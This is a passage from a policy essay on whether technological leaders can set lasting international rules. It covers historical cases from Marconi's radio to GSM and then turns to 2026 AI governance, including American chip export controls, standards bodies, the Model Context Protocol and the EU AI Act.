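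The EU can regulate AI through its AI Act even though it has few frontier developers. American influence over SWIFT came from the importance of the dollar and from sanctions law, and had little to do with interbank messaging technology. American controls on chip exports, however, depend heavily on a technological lead, because they lose their force if China can make equally good chips.

A lead therefore matters most for chokepoints, which also give other countries the strongest reason to look for alternatives.

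### Why using a chokepoint creates rivals

In the original game, the follower gets 2 from using the leader's standard and 0.5 from going alone. If the follower could pay 0.2 a year for a backup that raised its payoff from going alone to 1.5, it would gain an extra 1 from the backup if the leader cut it off and nothing otherwise. The backup would therefore be worth buying only if the yearly chance of being cut off were above 20 per cent. A follower that puts the chance at 5 per cent won't buy it, but it will if it then sees the leader cut off another country and raises its estimate to 30 per cent.

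The backup weakens the leader's threats. Without it, the follower would lose 1.5 if cut off, so it might accept demands that would leave it almost that much worse off. With the backup it would lose only 0.5, so the leader can demand only a third as much. If several countries share a backup, network effects may improve it until some of them prefer it to the leader's standard.

Cutting countries off too readily can also make others less willing to comply. A country that expects the leader to cut it off even if it complies has no reason to make concessions.

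Rival banks in Europe and the United States built SWIFT in the 1970s partly because they feared having to rely on a messaging system promoted by an American bank, First National City Bank. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on international communications, and Germany tried to develop wireless in response to British control of undersea telegraph cables. Farrell and Newman also describe how an American decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers seems to have made China rethink its dependence on foreign chips.

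In 2010, China withheld exports of rare earths, metals used in electronics and magnets, during a dispute with Japan. Drezner considers this one of the few times China seems to have used such leverage successfully, but judges that it weakened China's ability to coerce others in the long run.

The leader may still have years before the alternatives are good enough. Drezner expects networks to be more secure if a competitor would have to invest enormous sums to replace them, as is the case with advanced chip factories. He expects leaders to be more reluctant to use a network as a weapon if a new invention could quickly replace it.

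Building an alternative hub is hard even for rich countries. Farrell and Newman thought that the United States had most to fear from its European allies, because they control important hubs or could build their own. In 2019 Britain, France and Germany set up a payment channel called INSTEX so that companies could trade with Iran despite American sanctions, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023. European companies with American customers had little reason to risk using it.

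## What happened when earlier technology leaders tried to set the terms?

Leaders in radio, nuclear weapons, satellites, computer networks and mobile phones all tried to decide how others could use the technology. Some of their rules have lasted for decades, and others failed within a few years or never took effect. Each outcome depended on how big the lead was, what the leader asked for and what alternatives everyone else had.

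### Marconi's refusal to exchange messages

Guglielmo Marconi set up his radio company in London in 1897. Radio then carried Morse code, mostly between ships and the coast. The company had the best long-distance equipment and a wide network of coastal stations, but the market was still tiny. The Maritime Archaeology Trust (2021) counts only 139 vessels with Marconi equipment in mid-1907, most of them passenger ships.

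Marconi's operators refused to exchange messages with anyone using another maker's equipment, except in emergencies. A shipowner who wanted to reach a Marconi station therefore had to use Marconi's equipment. The company argued that its rivals had copied its patents and that different systems couldn't work together properly. Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* describes how the German emperor's brother couldn't send messages to either side of the Atlantic on his way home from the United States, because his ship carried German equipment.

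Germany, which supported Marconi's rival Telefunken, invited eight other countries to a conference in Berlin in August 1903. The head of the German delegation opened it by calling for rules against imposing one system on everyone, according to a history in the library of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Only Britain and Italy resisted. Luigi Solari, an Italian delegate, proposed that all countries adopt the best system for the time being, and made it fairly obvious that he meant Marconi's. Balbi found that Marconi's company was paying Solari that year.

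Italy had already agreed that its commercial stations would communicate only with other Marconi stations until 1917. In return, Marconi let the Italian government use his patents free of charge. Marconi offered to end the contract in 1905, but Italy, which would have lost free use of the patents, turned him down.

Other governments had good alternatives to Marconi's system. When 27 countries met in Berlin in 1906, the American delegates undermined Marconi's technical argument by announcing that their navy was using eight different systems and was entirely satisfied with the results. Their leader reported the announcement in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906).

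The conference agreed a treaty that required ships and coastal stations to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. A country could exempt some of its coastal stations if it opened others that followed the rule and met the public's needs. A separate agreement, which Britain and Italy didn't have to sign, covered messages between ships. Britain also wanted to allow an extra charge for messages between different systems, which would have helped it compensate Marconi. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reports that the conference overwhelmingly rejected this.

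Historians disagree about how hard Britain fought for the company. Howeth, who relied heavily on the American delegates, says Britain fought hard to defeat the main rule. Balbi, citing the conference documents, says Britain accepted the rule at once in exchange for the exemptions. Lykkebo, in *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, shows from Danish and British archives that Britain had lobbied small European states, mostly in the autumn of 1904, to get the company some advantage, though not a world monopoly. By 1906, Britain may have accepted that it would lose on the main rule and fought mainly over the exemptions.

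Some British politicians thought Britain shouldn't have given way at all. Hansard (1906) records Sir Edward Sassoon telling the House of Commons that if any country was to "call the tune for the rest of the world", it should be the largest maritime power. J. D. White replied that staying out of the treaty would hurt Britain too, because it carried much of the world's trade and its ships would suffer off foreign coasts.

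Australia's prime minister, Alfred Deakin, suggested in May 1907 that the conference would have collapsed if Britain had walked out, but Sydney Buxton, the British minister in charge of the post office, thought the treaty "would have gone through anyhow". A letter in New Zealand's Papers Past archive shows that the British government had decided to ratify it by the end of July.

The treaty took effect in July 1908. Marconi relaxed Italy's contract in 1911, and the company had dropped its policy by the next conference, in London in 1912. The United States was almost as slow to accept the rule, even though its own delegates had championed it. Marconi's American company told the Senate that the treaty would practically destroy the advantage it expected from its inventions, and the Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1912.

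Marconi's policy lasted about a decade. The rule that replaced it is still in force more than a century later, and the ITU's present convention requires mobile radio stations to exchange messages whatever system they use. Marconi's company did well under the new rule. In 1912 it took over the business of United Wireless, its largest American competitor, which it had sued for infringing Marconi's patents.

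### The atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949. No other leader in these five cases had such a complete lead, although the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in mid-1946.

In June of that year Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States at the UN, proposed an international authority to own or manage every activity that could easily lead to a bomb, starting with uranium mines. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only after the controls were working.

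The order of these steps was the main problem for the Soviet Union. It would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop working on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. It also expected Western countries to have a majority in the new authority. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. A treaty would first ban the bomb and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would come later. The Americans objected that they would be giving up their bombs with no way of knowing whether anyone else was building one.

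At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had little effect because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union. Historians still disagree about whether a more generous offer would have succeeded. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made agreement harder, but Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have refused any plan with inspectors.

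The Soviet Union instead built its own bomb, with help from spies in the American project, and tested it on 29 August 1949. Weeks earlier, the CIA had judged mid-1953 to be the most likely date for a first Soviet test. American officials had therefore been bargaining with a poor idea of how long their lead would last.

The United States couldn't dictate terms even while it had the only bombs. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year from June 1948. Congress had also ended nuclear cooperation in 1946, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped make the first bombs. Britain tested its own in 1952.

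France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, and China did so in 1964. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1967 the Americans and the Soviets both wanted to stop the spread, and that August they presented identical drafts of a treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes to the text, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970.

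The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise not to get any. In exchange, they can have civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, which has never joined, calls this discrimination. But nearly every country has joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

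Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The treaty isn't the only reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb had an American or Soviet promise of protection, and others couldn't have afforded one. But the treaty did offer its members a better deal than Baruch's plan had offered the Soviet Union. A country like Sweden, which had looked into building a bomb, gave up an option it might never have used and got a promise of restraint from its neighbours. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union permanently dependent on an authority it didn't trust, when it was only a few years from having a bomb.

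### Intelsat and American satellites

In the early 1960s a telephone call across an ocean had to go by radio or undersea cable, and cables had few lines. Satellites were expected to carry many more calls. The United States was the only Western country that could launch a satellite into the high orbit where it stays above the same part of the Earth. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to represent the country in a worldwide satellite system.

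That system became Intelsat, which 11 countries founded in August 1964 under a treaty reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members voted according to how much they invested. Comsat began with 61 per cent of the votes and western Europe with 30.5 per cent. Every member's share would shrink as more countries joined, but Comsat's couldn't fall below 50.6 per cent. Comsat also managed the system from day to day.

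Comsat could block any decision by itself, but passing an important one took at least 12.5 percentage points more than its own share of the vote, or 73.5 per cent at the start. Britain had 8.4 per cent and France 6.1 per cent, so Comsat could pass such a decision with the support of both, but not with either one alone.

European governments accepted this because their alternative was to rely on cables and wait years for satellites of their own. But they insisted that the arrangement be temporary, with a conference to replace it after five years. Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator at that conference, said in an interview for COMSAT History that Intelsat had until then been "very much a creature of the United States".

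The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 and took more than two years. It produced the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which is dated 20 August 1971 and took effect on 12 February 1973. Each member's share now depended on how much it used the system, and none could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board. Each country had one vote in an assembly of governments, which had less power than the board. Comsat also lost its job as manager, after a transition that ended in 1979.

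The United States could have blocked the new treaty, which needed the support of members with two-thirds of the investment. But it had promised a permanent agreement and wanted a single worldwide system. If it had kept its majority, some members might have put their money into a separate system. By 1983 Intelsat had grown from 19 members to 109, probably many more than would have joined an organisation that one American company controlled.

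The United States had more success with its launchers, but only for a time. France and Germany asked NASA to launch their own communications satellite, Symphonie. The Americans agreed only on condition that it didn't compete commercially with Intelsat, so Symphonie was limited to experiments when it launched in December 1974. The dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. By the late 1980s Ariane was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites.

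Comsat's guaranteed majority lasted eight and a half years. The treaty that replaced it lasted much longer, but the United States itself helped to end Intelsat's special position. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private American companies could compete with Intelsat. The Clinton White House later questioned, in a paper, whether an organisation so closely tied to governments should be moving into new services, and considered breaking it up or privatising it. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001.

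### The internet and its address book

TCP/IP is the set of rules by which computers on different networks exchange data. It divides a message into small packets, addresses each one and checks that they all arrive. Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn published the basic design in 1974, and the US Department of Defense paid for much of the work. On 1 January 1983, the department's experimental network, ARPANET, switched completely to TCP/IP.

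Most governments backed a rival to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that the standards body ISO had begun work on in the late 1970s. Telephone companies and most large computer makers supported it too. European governments hoped OSI would make them less dependent on IBM, whose machines worked best with other IBM machines. Even the American government chose OSI, and from 1990 it told federal agencies to buy compatible equipment.

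TCP/IP won because it was available, cheap and good enough. In 1983 the University of California, Berkeley, included it in its version of Unix, an operating system many universities already used. Anyone could read the TCP/IP specifications for free and write a program that followed them, whereas the official OSI documents cost money. OSI's committees also tried to satisfy everyone, and produced so many options that two products could both follow the standard and still not work together.

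The US National Science Foundation decided in 1985 that its new network for universities would use TCP/IP. That decision brought in many more users. The internet had about 1,000 computers in 1984, 100,000 in 1989 and a million in 1992. By then, a university that chose OSI would have had hardly anyone to exchange data with. The US government dropped its own OSI requirement in 1995.

American leadership mattered because American money funded the first design of TCP/IP and its first large groups of users. American organisations also got some lasting benefits. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, received nearly 17 million internet addresses when they were plentiful and sold millions of them decades later. But none of this lets the United States decide how others use TCP/IP, and China runs one of the world's strictest censorship systems on it.

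The United States kept more control over the domain name system, which Paul Mockapetris designed in 1983. The system turns a name such as bbc.co.uk into the numerical address of a computer. A computer that doesn't know the address starts with a short master list, the root, which shows where to look up names ending in .uk, .com and so on. If countries used different roots, the same name could lead to different websites, so everyone has a strong reason to use the same root.

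For years Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, managed the root under a contract with the American government. In 1998 the government handed the work to a new non-profit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), but kept the right to approve every change to the root. Before a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, many governments demanded a share in this oversight, and even the European Union wanted a new arrangement. The United States refused. The summit created an annual forum to discuss the internet, with no power to make decisions.

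The United States gave up its role voluntarily 11 years later. It had said in 1998 that its oversight would be temporary, but it did not announce a plan to end it until March 2014. Nine months earlier, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed how much internet traffic American agencies were collecting, which made foreign governments much less willing to trust an American supervisor. The contract with ICANN ended on 1 October 2016. ICANN is still a Californian organisation, so it must obey American law.

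Other countries could have set up rival roots at any time, and a few groups did, but hardly anyone used them. One reason may be that the American government rarely tried to use the root as a weapon. ICANN has been cautious too, and refused when Ukraine asked it to shut down Russia's domain names after the invasion of 2022. Still, Russia had passed a law in 2019 to create its own version of the domain name system in case someone cut it off.

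### Mobile phones from GSM to 5G

In the 1980s a car phone from West Germany didn't work in France or Britain, because each country had chosen its own standard. In 1982 European telephone authorities set up a committee to design a digital system for the whole continent, which became GSM. Operators from 13 countries agreed in 1987 to build GSM networks, and the European Community made its members reserve the same radio frequencies. The first commercial network opened in Finland in 1991.

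Europe's advantage was the size of this coordinated market. American regulators let operators choose their own technology, and the country ended up with several incompatible systems. Japan had a system that almost no other country used. An operator in Asia or Africa that chose GSM could buy from several competing suppliers, and its customers could use their phones in Europe. GSM had a billion users by 2004.

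The GSM standard was less open to manufacturers. Companies such as Nokia, Ericsson and the American firm Motorola owned patents that every GSM phone needed. They could trade licences with one another, but a newcomer with no patents to trade had to pay. This is partly why Japanese electronics companies played only a small part in the early GSM market.

Qualcomm, a San Diego company, had developed a different method called CDMA, which lets many phones share the same frequencies by giving each call its own code. Qualcomm's complete system was much less popular than GSM, but Europe and Japan also used CDMA when they designed the third generation of mobile networks (3G) in the late 1990s. Qualcomm and Ericsson settled a long patent fight in 1999, and Qualcomm then earned royalties from both the European standard and its American rival.

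Those royalties depended on where the phone was sold. Qualcomm typically charged up to 5 per cent of the price of a 3G phone, or $10 on a $200 phone. In 2015 China's competition regulator fined the company $975 million and made it calculate royalties on only 65 per cent of the price of phones sold in China. That lowered the royalty on a $200 phone there to $6.50. China could force this change, even though manufacturers couldn't avoid Qualcomm's patents, because Qualcomm needed the Chinese market.

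China also tried to create its own 3G standard, TD-SCDMA. The government had the country's largest operator, China Mobile, build a network for it in 2009, but hardly anyone outside China adopted the standard. Chinese companies had more influence when they joined 3GPP, the international body that writes the main mobile standards. Its members are mostly companies, and they usually decide by consensus.

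Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, sent many engineers to 3GPP and submitted many proposals for 5G. In November 2016, 3GPP's members had to choose how to protect signals from errors. Huawei favoured polar codes, a method invented by the Turkish scientist Erdal Arıkan. Qualcomm and others preferred a method invented by an American in the 1960s. The members chose polar codes for the signals that control the connection and the other method for users' data, so each side got part of what it wanted.

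Huawei went on to declare more patents as essential to 5G than any other company. Counts of declared patents exaggerate every company's influence, because companies choose which patents to declare and many turn out not to be essential. Huawei's success in the standards body didn't protect its sales in Australia, Britain and other countries that banned its equipment from their 5G networks. Phones in those countries still use methods that Huawei promoted.

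American sanctions against Huawei weakened the United States in standards meetings for a while. After the government restricted exports to Huawei in May 2019, some American companies stopped taking part in discussions with its engineers because they feared that sharing technical information might be illegal. In June 2020 the government changed the rules to let the companies take part again.

In *Power Shifts in International Standardization*, Passalacqua (2023) looked for combinations of conditions, such as technical innovation and a large economy, that nearly always go with a leading role in setting mobile standards. The study covers China, the United States, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and a group of European countries in each of the last three generations of mobile standards, for a total of 18 cases. Passalacqua scored each case on how far it met each condition.

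The most reliable combination was strong innovation, a large economy and domestic institutions that help companies and government work together. China and Europe in 5G were the clearest examples. Passalacqua concludes that when two countries are about equal in technology and wealth, these institutions make the difference. This fits what Mattli and Büthe found about European success in product standards. But the evidence is thinner than 18 cases suggests, because the same six competitors appear three times each. The study also assumes that a company's influence is its home country's.

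GSM is disappearing as operators close their old networks, but its successors come from a process that grew out of it. Europe's early lead therefore produced a lasting way of making standards, but it didn't give European companies permanent control of them or even keep those companies in the phone business. Nokia sold its phone division to Microsoft in 2014.

### What the lasting rules had in common

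| Case | Source of the lead | Others' best alternative | Rule and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi | Long-distance radio and many coastal stations | Equipment from rival makers | Refusal to exchange messages: about a decade. Compulsory exchange: since 1908 |
| Atomic bomb | Only country with the bomb | Building their own | Baruch Plan: never took effect. Non-Proliferation Treaty: since 1970 |
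| Intelsat | Satellites and launchers | Undersea cables | Comsat's majority: 1964 to 1973. Shared control: 1973 to 2001 |
| Internet | Working technology and early users | OSI, or a separate root | TCP/IP: since 1983. American oversight of the root: until 2016 |
| Mobile phones | A large coordinated market | American, Japanese and Chinese standards | GSM and its successors: since 1991 |

Five hand-picked cases can suggest which conditions help a rule last, but they can't establish how often leaders succeed. Historians write more about dramatic conflicts and standards that everyone still uses than about the many leaders who proposed a rule that nobody noticed, or whose terms everyone accepted without a fight. A fair estimate of the success rate would need a list of attempts compiled without knowing how they ended.

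In most of these cases, the rules that lasted were open to competitors. TCP/IP, GSM and the compulsory exchange of radio messages all let a competitor's customers onto the same network. Marconi's refusal to exchange messages kept others out, and Comsat's guaranteed majority kept them subordinate, but both ended within about ten years. Under open rules, the leader lost much of its control. Marconi could no longer use his coastal stations to sell equipment, and the inventors of TCP/IP never had a way to charge for it.

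Rules that were easy to adopt also did well. A university could try TCP/IP for almost nothing and leave OSI for later, while the Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to give up its most important weapons programme before it got anything in return. The rules that were easy to adopt also tended to be open, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was neither open nor easy to adopt, since it required most countries to give up nuclear weapons and allowed five others to keep them, but it has lasted for more than half a century. Both superpowers backed it, and each country that gave up nuclear weapons gained if its neighbours did the same.

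Leaders got better terms when others had no alternative, but usually not for long. Comsat's majority depended on a shortage of satellites and launchers that everyone expected to end, so the Europeans demanded an expiry date. The American government kept control of the internet's domain name root much longer. A second root would have been cheap to build but nearly useless unless others used it too, and the Americans gave users little reason to switch.

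Larger technological leads did not reliably produce more lasting rules. GSM began with a market and an agreement among neighbouring European countries, and most of the world ended up using it. The United States had the most one-sided lead of all when it alone had atomic weapons, but it secured a lasting rule about them only after the Soviet Union had ended that monopoly, and it did so with the Soviet Union as a partner.

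## Who is setting the rules for AI in 2026?

Any government can make rules for people on its own territory, but the winner-take-all claim is about the harder task of getting people elsewhere to follow them. In AI, the United States has done this mainly by setting conditions for buying advanced chips. International committees and companies set technical standards. The European Union has few leading AI developers, but its safety law has the most influence abroad.

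### American chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing to the whole world. Eighteen close allies could have bought chips freely. Most other countries would have been limited to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, a limit they could have doubled by signing an agreement with Washington. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries.

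The limits offended many governments whose cooperation the rule needed. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the restricted group. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement came before anyone had to comply with the rule.

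A narrower replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres anywhere in the world to get an American licence before using advanced chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, decides each application separately.

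Suppose a Malaysian company rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips to a Chinese AI developer. Although the chips are already in Malaysia, the Malaysian company has to get an American licence by mid-February 2027 or risk losing access to future chips. This is a clear case of a technology leader making a rule for a deal between foreigners.

Officials define "significant" with a measure called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The threshold is 12 million, or roughly 760 of the H100 chips that Nvidia launched in 2022, which score about 15,800 each. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips with the same score. Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of several separate sites, but it would probably cross the limit if it connected them to train one model.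 The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so the company could still rent any number of H100s for recommending products or videos.

The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that they will reach unauthorised users. American companies with data centres there don't need a licence if the exporter reports the shipment. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

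### What chip buyers have accepted

Four days after the rule took effect, the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, six times the Diffusion Rule's basic limit. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar must control physical and network access to the chips, and sellers of computing power must check who their customers are. American officials will monitor all this continuously.

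The U.S. Department of Commerce listed conditions only on access to the chips, not on how Qatar's courts, schools or hospitals may use AI. The deal therefore gives Washington considerable control over the data centres but very little over Qatari law.

Some buyers have made larger concessions to get American technology, including giving up business with China. G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised in 2023 to phase out Chinese hardware and then sold its shares in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. In November 2025 the United States approved chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, each up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

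Compliance hasn't always protected a country from further demands. In July 2025, after American complaints about smuggling, Malaysia began to require a permit for anyone exporting American AI chips or shipping them onwards. Sixteen months later, it was nevertheless one of the five countries on the new licence list. American officials may have had good evidence that chips were being smuggled, but other governments could reasonably conclude that they would gain little by tightening their own laws.

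### Exporting the "American AI technology stack"

The administration also wants buyers to choose American technology voluntarily. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote complete packages of American AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, says the aims are to make the United States the world's supplier of AI, bring partners into an American-led ecosystem and counter Chinese influence.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires each group of companies applying to join the programme to offer hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Officials normally look for at least 51 per cent American content in the hardware and at least 51 per cent American ownership of the models. A group can't include Chinese members, subcontractors or local partners, or offer a Chinese open-weight model.

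These conditions bind the sellers. A foreign health ministry can buy part of a package without taking the rest, and the published terms don't stop it from using Chinese software in another department. In exceptional cases, a company from the buyer's own country can supply the main hardware or the model.

The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications by the deadline. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November. American diplomats will show the groups' packages to foreign customers as options to choose from, and the sellers get faster export reviews and help applying for federal finance. From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

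The programme will extend American influence only if it wins customers who would otherwise have bought elsewhere. For example, Washington gains no new influence when a London bank that already uses Microsoft's cloud chooses a package that includes Microsoft. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. CNAS (2025) had similarly advised concentrating money on "swing markets", strategically important countries where private companies might invest too little.

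### How China has responded

China has reduced its dependence on American chips partly by refusing to buy some that it was allowed to have. In September 2025 its internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. Reuters reported two months later that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese chips. These orders gave Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers while their products were still worse than Nvidia's.

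Chinese factories still make far too few advanced chips to close the gap in computing power, but Huawei's chips are good enough to serve some of DeepSeek's users. An AI exhibition in Shanghai in July 2026 displayed chips made without any American parts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

China has also copied the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to trade certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, including goods made outside China. It suspended the rules within weeks, as part of a truce with Trump. The episode suggests that the United States can't impose conditions on China without risking conditions in return.

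The other Chinese response is to give models away. Xi Jinping, China's leader, promoted open AI at a Shanghai conference held alongside the exhibition, and complained that some countries had stretched the idea of national security too far. A foreign company with no access to American models can use a Chinese one. This weakens American control over access to AI but gives China little control, because China can't switch off downloaded copies.

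### Who leads the standards committees

International standards for AI come mainly from SC 42, a joint committee that ISO and the IEC set up in 2017. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs the committee's secretariat, but the committee first met in Beijing, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei at the time.

The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI, for example by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and keeping records. Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and Anthropic have all been certified to it. The standard sets no maximum level of risk, so two companies can both comply while making very different decisions about the same dangerous model.

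European committees have a more direct route to legal power. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, created a joint AI committee in 2021, and Denmark's standards body runs its secretariat. A company that follows the committee's approved standards is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the EU's AI Act. The committee can't simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard mostly helps an organisation manage risks to its own goals, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people.

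American companies can influence the European standards too. Microsoft and IBM, for instance, have employees on the committee as members of national delegations. Mattli and Büthe found this kind of early participation very valuable in product standards, and a company doesn't need a European headquarters to take part.

In the United States, the main public body is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, gives companies a common way to identify and reduce risks. Singapore worked with NIST to match the framework to its own testing scheme, so that companies could use both without duplicating work. But the Trump administration has since ordered NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from it. If the framework changes with each American election, foreign governments may find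 it less attractive.

The export programme's call for proposals accepts American cybersecurity standards "or comparable frameworks appropriate to the target markets", so it doesn't require NIST's rules. American officials evidently thought some customers would want to keep their own frameworks.

### How companies made a standard for AI agents

A company created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), probably the most widely followed standard of the period. AI agents often need to use other software, such as a calendar or a customer database. Without a common format, developers have to build a separate connection between each AI application and each tool, so ten applications and 100 tools would need up to 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol such as MCP, developers need only 110 adapters, one for each application and one for each tool.

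Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, when OpenAI had far more users. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would too. Alibaba and Baidu added support that spring. By the end of the year, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, the programs that connect tools to AI applications. The network effect was strong because each new tool made the protocol more useful to every application that supported it.

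Anthropic gained very little authority over other companies in this way. Anyone can use MCP for free, and in December 2025 Anthropic handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI helped set up the new foundation. Google had made a similar choice that June with Agent2Agent, its protocol for letting agents from different companies work together.

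Anthropic has a lot of control over its models but little over the protocol MCP, as its treatment of Chinese companies shows. In September 2025 it stopped selling Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based, but those companies can still use MCP.

Governments have mostly followed the companies. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, started an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, 15 months after MCP appeared. CAISI can still do useful work on security, because MCP makes it easy to connect agents to tools but doesn't guarantee that the tools are safe.

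### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. It can also apply when only the results are used there, for instance if a Brazilian company uses AI to rank job applicants for a German employer. The Act bans a few uses and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and separate ones for developers of general-purpose models.

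Since August 2025, those developers have had to document their models and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

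The EU's influence beyond its borders, known as the Brussels effect, is strongest where a developer can't easily treat Europeans separately. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies would train one for Europe and another for everyone else. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities because of the AI Act, its American and Indian users benefit from the same tests.

Features and licences are much easier to divide by region. In 2024 Meta's licence for its image-capable Llama models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Europeans also sometimes wait months for features that Americans already have. In these cases the EU's rules affect what companies sell in Europe without changing what they do elsewhere.

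The Act has also influenced foreign laws, though these are usually milder. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does with high-risk ones. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer.

The EU itself has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The new dates are in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). One reason for the delay was that European committees hadn't finished the standards companies would need to show compliance.

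The delay makes the Act a less convincing model for other countries, since nobody can yet see how its largest part works. But the amendment also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of real people, starting on 2 December, according to the European Commission. Foreign companies must obey the ban to keep their European customers.

### Voluntary promises in Washington, Paris and Manchester

The United States has no comparable federal law on AI safety. Instead, on 29 September 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose AI company is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee at each company to review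 the results. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that they agreed to protections against AI getting into systems without permission.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The text allows for turning the steps into law later. If the companies keep their promises, the accord could improve models used worldwide, but foreign governments have no part in checking whether the companies comply.

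American states have gone further than the federal government. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws that require leading developers to disclose how they test for catastrophic risks, according to ChinaTechNews. Most of the leading American developers are in California, so its legislature can regulate them more directly than most national governments can.

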